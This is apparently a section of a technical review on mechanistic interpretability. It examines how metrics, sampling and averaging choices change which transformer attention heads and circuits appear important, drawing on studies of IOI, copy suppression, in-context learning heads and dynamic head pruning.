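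Detection exaggerates the disagreement in one respect, because a small difference in score moved head 11.10 across the cutoff. The head was 1.7 standard deviations below the mean on probability, so it probably still ranked near the bottom. The cutoff also depends on the other heads, since a few large effects raise the standard deviation and make the remaining heads harder to detect.

The floor on probabilities doesn't explain why KL misses both negative heads in the second row. KL from the clean output grows without limit as the patched run's probability for the right name approaches zero, so it can still increase when a patch lowers that probability further. Zhang and Nanda don't give a reason for the misses. But KL was the only metric that detected a negative head on the greater-than task, so these results don't show whether KL is generally better or worse than logit difference at finding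 negative heads.

The logit difference for the greater-than task also has a flaw. Zhang and Nanda sum the logits of all endings above the start year and subtract the sum for those below it. If the start year ends in 45, there are 54 endings above it and 45 below, so a head that adds 1 to the logit of every two-digit ending raises the metric by 9. Using averages instead of sums would cancel this effect. The effect may or may not explain why only the logit difference detects head 10.4.

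The results for different metrics overlap most on the strongest heads. On the documentation task, heads 3.0 and 3.6 typically had the largest effects and were found with all three metrics. Earlier research had also identified these two as the heads that move the right argument to the end of the prompt. However, no list in the table comes close to including all 26 IOI heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes that different combinations of method and metric yield different, incomplete subsets of the IOI heads.

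Zhang and Nanda also found that the metric affects results for MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. They patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. These results are for MLP layers, not attention heads, but they show that the metric can affect where in a prompt a computation seems to happen.

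### Changing the metric in automated circuit discovery

An automated search applies its metric thousands of times, so a small bias can accumulate. Conmy and colleagues ran their search, ACDC, once with KL and once with the metric that earlier researchers had used for each task. They did the same with subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. They scored each method on how well it separated the connections in the published circuit from all the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

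| Task | Task metric | ACDC with KL | ACDC with task metric | Probing with KL | Probing with task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Python documentation | Logit difference | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

(The text of the paper says that ACDC did better on the documentation task with the task metric, but the scores show a slight decline.)

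ACDC did much worse on IOI and greater-than with the task metrics than with KL, although the original researchers had used the task metrics to find those circuits. But probing did about equally well with either metric on greater-than, so the way the search uses the metric must matter too. ACDC accepts any removal that improves the metric, so with a task metric it can keep removing whatever weakens the behaviour. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues obtained small networks with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

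The same rule explains why Zhang and Nanda detected negative heads with the logit difference, while ACDC with the same metric didn't find them at any threshold. Zhang and Nanda accepted large effects in either direction, whereas ACDC keeps only connections that help increase the logit difference. With KL divergence, ACDC did recover the negative heads, but only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 of 32,923 connections and included several heads that aren't in the published circuit.

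On IOI, Conmy and colleagues tried having ACDC keep every connection that changes the logit difference, whether up or down. This recovered the circuit even less well than using the ordinary logit difference did.

They also compared KL with loss on a task where the model has to continue a repeated sequence. They selected circuits by KL, then measured them by loss, and the results looked very similar. This is some evidence that KL and loss agree when the right continuation is clear, but the experiment compared whole circuits and did not rank heads.

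Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a better KL score means that a circuit reproduces more of the model's answers. They made random edits to published circuits for four tasks, keeping the size constant, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its output on another prompt. They measured KL on 100 prompts and agreement with the original model's answers on 100 others, except on greater-than, where they counted correct answers instead of agreement. The circuit with the better KL score had the worse answers in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task.

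The highest figure comes from an acronym-completion task, where each circuit consisted of eight whole attention heads. In the misranked pairs for that task, the circuit with the better KL scored an average of 4 percentage points lower on answers. Some of these reversals must be sampling noise, since each measurement used only 100 prompts. But across the four tasks, the circuit with the better KL scored at least 5 points lower in 333 reversals, which are harder to attribute to chance.

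KL did less well on circuits from automated searches, where it ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Geng and colleagues also calculated logit differences and probability differences from the same runs and found misrankings with those metrics too, so replacing KL with one of them doesn't remove the problem.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information from its prompt without further training. One way to measure it is to show the model a few solved examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and check whether it gets the next one right. Another is to compare the model's loss early and late in a long text, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. Researchers have often treated these as measures of the same ability.

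Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that different heads matter for the two measures. They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, and compared two kinds of head:

- **Induction heads.** Yin and Steinhardt fed each model a random sequence of 50 tokens, followed by the same sequence again. They scored each head by how much attention it paid, during the repeat, to the token that had come next the first time.
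- **Function vector heads.** These carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt took a head's average output on normal prompts for a task and patched it into prompts with shuffled example answers. The score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common. In the remaining five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores are still related, because in most models the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes heads that partly act as function vector heads, which could make induction look more important than it is.

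To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt ran the ablations twice. They first replaced the outputs of the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking with their averages. They then repeated this with an exclusion rule that spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. They also measured the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied documents.

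| Measure | Removing induction heads | Removing function vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, no exclusion | More harmful than removing random heads | Most harmful, especially in larger models |
| Few-shot accuracy, with exclusion | About as harmful as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Still very harmful |
| Early loss minus late loss, with exclusion | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows as models grow |

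The results also depend on model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and in models below 160 million parameters, neither kind affected the loss measure much more than random heads did. Earlier research that attributed in-context learning to induction heads relied mainly on small models and the loss measure, which helps explain why it reached a different conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason.

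The experiment doesn't isolate the metric, however. Few-shot accuracy comes from prompts with solved examples, while the loss difference comes from Pile text, so the metric and the data change together. A cleaner test would measure the loss on the answers in the few-shot prompts, or track how that loss falls as the model sees more examples. If function vector heads still mattered most, the data would be a more likely cause of the split than the metric.

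The way Yin and Steinhardt select heads also favours function vector heads on few-shot accuracy. Their function vector score measures a head's causal effect on the answers to few-shot prompts, whereas their induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens. They reduced the problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing them on others, but both sets of tasks use the same kind of prompt, so it isn't surprising that a score based on correct answers predicts them better than the induction score does.

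The loss measure has a separate weakness because it is a difference. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. If removing a head raises both by 0.5, predictions are much worse, but the difference is still 0.4, so the head scores zero. A small effect on this measure therefore doesn't mean function vector heads are unimportant for ordinary text.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary model with one that runs some of its layers twice. The second model had higher loss than the ordinary model, even at the end of the text, but its loss fell more between early and late tokens. Measured by that fall, the second model seems better at in-context learning, but the larger fall partly reflects its higher loss at the start.

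Kapl and colleagues also ablated heads in these models and in a third model, which they had grown during training by duplicating layers. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one. The division of labour that Yin and Steinhardt found may therefore depend on how a model was built and trained, as well as on its size.

### Heads that encode a concept and heads that produce the answer

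Some importance scores don't use an output metric. They rank heads by what a researcher can read from the heads' activity, such as whether a head responds similarly to all prompts about antonyms. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared this kind of score with a causal one on the same prompts. The prompts covered seven concepts, including antonyms, translation and past tenses, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

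The causal score measured how much patching a head changed the probability of the right answer, much like Yin and Steinhardt's function vector score. For the other score, Opiełka and colleagues calculated how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table of 1s and 0s marking whether each pair shared a concept. A head scores highly if it represents "antonym" in much the same way in an English question, a French question and a multiple-choice question.

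| Model | Shared heads in top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two top-five lists shared no heads in any of the four models. Two unrelated rankings would usually give the same result, so this shows that the rankings don't agree, not that they are opposed. They are somewhat related further down. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads, Opiełka and colleagues found that the two top-100 lists shared six heads, while two random lists of 100 would share about two.

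A steering experiment suggests that the model uses what the concept heads encode, even though most heads had a causal score close to zero. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They added the combined output of either the top causal heads or the top concept heads, taken from antonym prompts. When those prompts were open questions in English, the causal heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points and the concept heads raised it by 49. When they were multiple-choice questions, the causal heads mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because they carried the format along with the task. The concept heads still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

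Ablation results support the same conclusion. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of 17 models in three ways for a task of completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They zeroed the top heads in each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads.

| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
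|---|---|---|
| Patching effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Consistent encoding of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain activity on the task | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the concept heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, so the concept heads contributed to this task. They were less important than the causal heads by a measure similar to the one used to select the causal heads. Similarity to brain activity was almost unrelated to the patching effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

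Novelty heads, as Pinier and colleagues call them, are the clearest case of heads that look important but have little effect. They attend to the odd symbol out, such as the B in AAABAAA, where people also tend to look. Removing the 800 heads that best fitted this description from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Novelty heads also had little effect on eight other tasks. They could still matter for something untested, and other heads may compensate when they are missing, but their striking attention pattern is a poor guide to their effect on the answer.

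A single output metric can also give the same score to heads with different roles. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that removing either function vector heads or concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word, lowers translation accuracy. Patching the function vector heads from one translation prompt into another changed the language of the answer for some language pairs, while patching the concept induction heads changed its meaning. Accuracy can't distinguish these roles because a correct translation needs both the right language and the right meaning.

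### Distorted measurements and different questions

Some of these disagreements arise because one metric distorts the quantity that both are meant to measure. Zhang and Nanda used probability and logit difference to measure how far a head moves the model towards the right name. Probability missed head 11.10 because the probability of the right name had almost no room to fall. When they used a noise-based corruption that left this probability at 0.13, the disagreement disappeared, and probability detected both negative heads, including 11.10.

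Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite distortion. In an arithmetic experiment on GPT-J's MLP layers, Zhang and Nanda tested an existing metric based on the relative change in the answer's probability. This metric counts a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.11. It produced an extremely sharp peak at a few layers, mostly because the right answer had such a small probability in the corrupted run.

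Rounding errors can also distort a ranking. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked one library's KL scores for individual connections against a more precise calculation. In three tests on GPT-2 models with 32-bit arithmetic, 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were negative or wrong by more than 10%. The errors affected scores below about one millionth, so the highest-scoring connections kept roughly the same order. In a test with 16-bit arithmetic, only 2.5% of the scores were wrong, but the top 1,000 connections had an overlap of 0.849 with the correct list.

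Few-shot accuracy and the fall in loss over a long text measure different things, as do a head's effect on the answer and how consistently it encodes a concept. A head can therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other without either score being wrong. Averaging the two rankings would hide this disagreement, and rescaling the scores or calculating them more accurately wouldn't resolve it.

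The cause of a disagreement isn't always obvious, and sometimes it is the intervention. In Geng and colleagues' random edits to the greater-than circuit, the worse circuit scored better on KL in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with those from other prompts. When they used zeros instead, the figure rose to 53.4%, with the same metric and circuits. They also took 100 persistent misrankings and restored selected signals from the intact model, which reversed 96 of them. Because they chose these cases, the result doesn't show how often the intervention is to blame. But a misranking by KL may come from the unusual inputs that an ablation creates for the remaining heads, in which case a different metric calculated from the same runs could easily misrank the circuits too.

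## Heads that matter on a small share of inputs

Most of the scores so far are averages over inputs, which can't distinguish a head with a small effect on every input from one with a large effect on a few. Suppose removing head X raises the loss by 2 nats on 0.5% of inputs and changes nothing on the rest, while removing head Y raises the loss by 0.02 nats on every input. X has a mean effect of 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 nats, half of Y's, so Y ranks higher. Yet on the inputs where X matters, removing it divides the probability of the correct token by about 7.4, while removing Y lowers that probability by only about 2%.

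The ranking is right for choosing which of the two heads to delete when the goal is the lowest average loss, since that head is X. It is misleading when a reader takes X's low score to mean that X does little, for example when deciding which heads to study or whether a pruned model will handle unusual inputs.

### How many inputs a rare effect needs

A sample of 100 random inputs will probably include none of X's cases. The chance of this is 0.995^100, or 61%, and X then scores zero. If the sample includes exactly one case (a 30% chance), X's mean is 0.02, which ties it with Y. If it includes two or more (9%), X outranks Y. No sample of 100 inputs can produce X's true mean of 0.01.

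The standard deviation of X's effect is 2 × √(0.005 × 0.995) = 0.141, so the standard error of the mean over n inputs is 0.141/√n. Reducing it to 0.002, a fifth of the mean, takes about 5,000 inputs, only about 25 of which would be ones where X matters. A sample of 500 inputs, the number Zhang and Nanda used, would include none of these 8% of the time. This would be a problem on ordinary text, but it was not for Zhang and Nanda, because their IOI prompts all call for the same behaviour.

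These figures hold only for independent inputs, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. If X acts only in one kind of document, such as computer code, then 5,000 tokens from five documents provide little more evidence than five independent inputs.

*Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a single text sequence works about as well as many for choosing which attention layers to delete. This finding doesn't carry over to single heads with rare effects, because a whole layer contains dozens of heads, and at least some of them will be active on almost any text.

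### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, is a real case somewhere between X and Y. *Copy Suppression* studied it on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and found one main behaviour with three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
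2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, including the correct one, "war".

The same thing happens after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the model leans towards predicting a second "Adobe" but the next word is "passwords".

To find where the head matters most, the researchers mean-ablated its effect on the output and recorded the change in loss for each completion (each next-token prediction). The 5% of completions with the largest effects accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. The average effect in that group was therefore 10 times the overall average and 19 times the average in the other 95%. The top 5% would account for all of head X's effect and 5% of head Y's.

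The researchers then checked a sample of completions from the top 5% against three conditions, one for each step. First, a token from earlier in the text had to be among the model's 10 strongest predictions just before head 10.7 acts. They measured these predictions with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to its intermediate vectors. Second, that token had to be one of the two that the head attended to most. Third, it had to be one of the 10 whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of completions met all three conditions.

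Choosing completions by their loss favours those where the head improved the prediction, so the 80% figure describes what the head does when it helps most. If the Adobe sentence had continued with "Adobe", removing the head would have lowered the loss, and the completion would not have been in the top 5%.

The head's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of text. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the 10 it suppresses most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". In real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the 10 most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

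To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They mean-ablated what it brings from all earlier tokens except the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From those tokens, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared this partial ablation with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

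share explained = 1 − (average KL after the partial ablation) / (average KL after the whole ablation)

The share explained was 76.9% overall. When the completions were sorted into 100 equal groups by the KL divergence from the whole ablation, the share rose to 88.1% in the most affected group, so the explanation works best where the head has most influence.

The 76.9% share is a ratio of two averages, so completions with large effects dominate it, and it is not the fraction of the time that the head suppresses copies. Small effects count for more in the absolute change in loss, and by that measure copy suppression explained only 45% overall, though 73.3% in the most extreme group. The formula can also give high values for other heads. With only one half of the partial ablation applied, either the limit on source tokens or the limit on outputs, many heads in the last three layers kept more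 than 50% of their effect. With both applied, head 10.7 still had the highest share of all the heads tested.

### Why the same head looks harmful on IOI

Removing head 10.7 raises the average loss on web text but improves the logit difference on IOI. Copy suppression explains both results. On web text, the repeated word that the model would otherwise predict is often wrong, so suppressing it helps on average. In every IOI prompt, the right answer is a name that has already appeared. The name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit, just as it does for "Adobe", which reduces the logit difference.

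*Copy Suppression* tested this account by replacing what the two negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts containing three unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to the two names in the original prompt, with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. So the negative heads depend on the name movers, but they respond to more than the prediction of "Mary". When the researchers separated the direction that encodes this prediction from the rest of the name movers' signal, the rest was slightly more important for the attention of head 10.7.

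This dependence also explains why ablating the name movers makes the negative heads push less against "Mary". This reduction accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

IOI also makes the head seem active more often than it is on ordinary text, because every IOI prompt triggers it. A templated dataset can make a rare effect appear constant, and this one also selects cases where the effect is unhelpful.

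### Heads that act only in certain phrases

Head 10.7 responds to a situation that can arise with almost any word, but other heads are much more specific. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for heads that activate "next-token neurons", which are MLP neurons whose output promotes one particular token. For each of these neurons in GPT-2 Large, they took the 20 prompts that activated it most, out of 10,000 from the Pile. They counted a head as active on a prompt if it raised the neuron's activation by at least two standard deviations more than the average head did.

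One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Another head activated the neuron for "number" in rankings ("peaked at number one"), and a different one activated it in identifiers ("passport number"). Each of these heads would have a very low average importance over all text, because the phrases are rare.

Neo and colleagues then zeroed individual heads and measured the probability of the neuron's token. In GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, it fell significantly more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive. The falls were small compared with the original probabilities, perhaps because other heads respond to the same phrases or compensate for the missing one. So a head with a rare role doesn't necessarily have a large effect like X's, even on the inputs where it is active.

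### Choosing heads for each input

If different inputs need different heads, a model could skip more heads by choosing which to skip for each input than by always skipping the same ones. Suppose a toy model has ten heads, each input needs two of them, and every pair is equally common. The model can skip 80% of its heads without harming its output if it chooses them for each input. Removing the same five heads for every input leaves both needed heads in place on only 22% of inputs, and removing even one head harms the output on 20% of inputs.

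In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether real models work like this, using OPT models with 30 to 175 billion parameters. They ran each input twice, first recording which heads produced large outputs and then using only those heads. For a given token, they could silence up to 80% of heads on average and still get similar predictions. They also confirmed that different examples used different heads.

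Running the whole model first to find the necessary heads saves no time, but small networks can be trained to predict them. With these predictors, OPT-175B could skip about half of its heads, and its average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 65.1% to 64.9%.

Later studies chose heads in similar ways but could skip fewer of them in most models.

| Study and model | Heads chosen for each | Heads skipped | Effect on accuracy |
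|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, OPT models | Token, after a full run | Up to 80% | Similar predictions |
| Liu and colleagues, OPT-175B | Token, by a predictor | About 50% | 65.1% to 64.9% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, OPT-66B | Token, by a predictor | 70% | 57.0% to 56.0% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Token, by a predictor | 50% | 60.8% to 59.4% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Token, by a predictor | 37.5% (in groups) | 72.4% to 71.2% |
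| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 14 models | Prompt | 12% | Within 1% on a knowledge test |

In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) kept every head in the first layer and skipped the same share of heads in each later layer. In OPT-66B they also skipped part of the MLP layers, so skipping heads doesn't account for the whole drop in accuracy. Larger models tolerated more skipping. When only the 30% of heads with the largest outputs stayed on in each layer, the loss rose by about 0.05 nats in OPT-66B and 0.32 nats in OPT-6.7B, which is a tenth the size.

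Llama 2 7B's average accuracy over nine tests fell by 1.4 points, but nearly all of the loss was on two of them. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points on MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and by 7.6 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It fell by no more than half a point on any of the other seven. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need more heads.

The 12% in the last row comes from Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They could skip 21% of heads on a test of physical common sense and 14% on a test of pronouns. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was an average output much smaller than that of other heads in its layer. They zeroed at most about 30% of heads. The figures are slightly optimistic because they picked the best of several measures for each model after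 seeing the results.

They found fewer spare heads than Liu and colleagues, probably in part because they decided only once per prompt which heads to zero, and their MMLU prompts are around 3,000 tokens long. A head that is inactive for 2,990 of those tokens may be essential for the other ten, so zeroing it throughout can still change the answer. Averaging a head's output over the prompt also recreates the problem of head X on a smaller scale, since a brief burst of activity barely changes the average.

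It is harder to say how much better choosing heads per input is than using a fixed mask. Liu and colleagues report a trade-off between speed and accuracy up to seven times better than with fixed masks, but that figure combines heads with MLP parameters. Neither Shrestha and colleagues nor Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compare their choices with a fixed mask of the same size. Michel and colleagues could remove up to 40% of heads with fixed masks, but their models were much smaller and each was tested on its own task, so subtracting 40% from 80% would not measure the benefit of choosing per input.

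Usage patterns offer some indirect evidence. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often each head was among the most active in its layer over 100,000 tokens. Some heads were active far more often than others, but in most layers of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, activity was spread fairly evenly across heads. In those layers, any fixed mask would remove heads that many tokens use. However, Liu and colleagues found that the number of heads used by at least one input in a batch grew more slowly than the batch, so inputs share some heads.

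A few heads may be safe to remove for all inputs. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, called an attention sink, although it carries little meaning. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some heads in deeper layers do this at any input length, and based a fixed pruning rule on them. But this pattern is an unreliable sign that a head is idle. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used attention to the first token to choose which heads to skip for each prompt, they could skip only 4.6% of heads on MMLU, compared with 12% for their other measures.

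### A circuit that is right on average

Averages can also hide differences between prompts when researchers evaluate circuits. On its own, the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference on average. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated this percentage for each prompt. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

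The most extreme percentages probably come from the formula more than from the circuit. Each percentage is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so it becomes very large when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 98%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they averaged the percentages instead.

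An unstable ratio can't explain all of the variation. The circuit consistently recovered more of the logit difference on prompts that name the right answer second, as the example about John and Mary does, than on prompts that name it first. GPT-2 small may use somewhat different heads for the two word orders. Or it may use the same heads, but the averages that replace the rest of the model disturb one order more. Scoring heads separately for each order would help distinguish these explanations.

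Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, because a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour on some prompts and loses it on others could still score well on average.

### Summaries that keep the tail

A researcher who saves each head's effect on each input before averaging can summarise rare effects without running the model again. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) keeps this kind of record, removing one head at a time and noting whether the model solves each of 500 maths problems. A table for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 5,000 inputs would have 720,000 entries, which is a small file.

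The next table gives several summaries of the effects of heads X and Y. The last column shows Y again, with random measurement error (mean zero, standard deviation 0.1 nats) added to each effect.

| Summary | X | Y | Y with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
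| Share of total effect in the top 5% | 100% | 5% | 57% |
| Mean over inputs where the head is active | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

**Quantiles** are easy to understand, but a single quantile can miss the effect completely. X acts on 0.5% of inputs, so its 99th percentile is zero. Higher quantiles depend on very little data, since only five of 5,000 inputs lie above the 99.9th percentile. Plotting the whole range avoids picking a cutoff, and *Copy Suppression* does roughly this with 100 groups.

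**The mean of the worst 1%** uses every input beyond the cutoff, so it is steadier than a quantile in the same region. But it needs as many inputs as the ordinary mean, because both estimates depend on how many of X's cases are in the sample. With 5,000 inputs, the worst 1% is 50 inputs, of which about 25 are X's cases. The standard error is then about 0.2 on a value of 1, or 20%, which is the same percentage as for the ordinary mean.

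The share of the effect in the top 5% of inputs measures how concentrated a head's effect is. A head with a negligible effect can have a share of 100%, so readers also need the mean effect to interpret the share. The share can exceed 100% when a head helps on some inputs and hurts on others. If the top 5% of inputs add 0.05 to a head's mean effect and the rest subtract 0.03, the mean is 0.02 and the share is 250%. Dividing by the sum of the positive effects alone keeps the share at or below 100%.

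All three summaries sort inputs by the measured effect, so they pick up chance errors along with real effects. In the last column of the table, noise alone raises Y's worst 1% from 0.02 to 0.29 and its top-5% share from 5% to 57%, which is higher than the share for head 10.7. The single worst case is even more sensitive to noise. If 144 heads had no effect and each was measured on 1,000 inputs with this amount of noise, the largest of the 144,000 measured effects would typically be around 0.45 nats.

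With resample ablation, much of this noise comes from the choice of replacement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, using outputs from 15 other prompts as replacements. The results varied substantially between replacements, and they warn that the method needs a fairly large sample of replacements. If all of Y's noise came from this source, averaging over 15 replacements would reduce it from 0.1 to 0.026 and the worst 1% from 0.29 to 0.09, but would take 15 times as many runs.

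It takes less compute to find the worst inputs with one set of replacements and then measure only those inputs again with another set. Y's apparent extremes would fall back to about 0.02 nats, while X's cases would still show about 2 nats.

Repeating the measurement doesn't remove noise that comes from the text itself. When the metric is the loss, a completion can reach the top 5% because of which word the writer happened to choose, and the repeat measurement uses the same word. Sorting by KL avoids this, but it also selects completions where the head had a large and harmful influence.

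**The mean over active inputs** does not select inputs by their effect, as long as "active" is defined using only the intact model. Noise then cancels out as it does in an ordinary mean, so the last row of the table gives the right answer for Y. The drawback is that someone has to choose the definition. Neo and colleagues used a head's push on a particular neuron, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the size of its output relative to its layer. Both rules need a threshold. A rule that is too loose dilutes the effect. If it marks 5% of inputs as active for X, including all of X's real cases, the mean over active inputs drops from 2 to 0.2.

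An active head can show little effect when ablated, even with a good activity threshold, because later layers can compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues found that this often happened, in part, when they ablated a whole attention layer. The mean effect over active inputs should be reported with the share of inputs that are active. For X, that is "2 nats on 0.5% of inputs", and multiplying the two numbers gives the ordinary mean of 0.01 nats.

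## Signed averages, absolute averages and heads that hurt performance

A head's mean effect can also be small because large effects cancel out. To see how much cancels, let P be the average help over all inputs and N the average harm:

P = mean of max(Δ, 0)

N = mean of max(−Δ, 0)

The signed mean is P − N, and the mean absolute effect is P + N. If a head helps by 0.5 on half of the inputs and harms by 0.5 on the rest, P and N are both 0.25. The head then scores 0 on the signed mean and 0.5 on the mean absolute effect. Anyone who knows both averages can work out P, which is half their sum, and then N. (With KL, which has no sign, N is always zero and the two averages are equal.)

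Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, measured cancellation with the ratio 1 − |P − N| / (P + N), where P is the total size of a head's helpful effects and N is the total size of its harmful ones. The ratio is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when P and N are equal. In models of several sizes, they found that a head's helpful and harmful effects often cancel across IOI prompts.

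Masking a head can also correct a single answer or make it wrong. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, masked heads one at a time in the later layers of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. On a question about which uranium compounds are more dangerous, masking any one of eight heads turned a right answer into a wrong one. On another question, masking some heads corrected a mistake. The eight heads probably don't all specialise in uranium. The model was probably already close to giving the wrong answer, so the small effect of masking any one of them was enough to change it.

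### Where the absolute value goes

"Absolute average" is ambiguous, because researchers can drop the signs at different stages. Suppose a head's effects on the two tokens of one short text are +0.6 and −0.2, and its effects on the two tokens of another are −0.6 and +0.2.

| Where the signs are dropped | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 | 0.4 |
| Per example | (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.2 |
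| After averaging everything | size of (0.2 − 0.2) / 2 | 0 |

Dropping the signs later can never raise the score, because it gives effects more chances to cancel.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how much the treatment of signs affects the ranking of connections between components of GPT-2 small. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection at each position in the IOI prompts. They then ranked the connections twice, once taking absolute values at every position and once taking them only after summing over the positions in a prompt. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, and the rank correlation at the top was 0.760. Changing only the sample of prompts had a much smaller effect, with lists that differed by 3.9% and a correlation of 0.985.

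Total cancellation can still be modest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* made a similar check in five models and found that summing over positions cancelled 7% to 13% of the total. The tasks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even a small amount of cancellation can reorder a ranking if it falls mostly on a few components.

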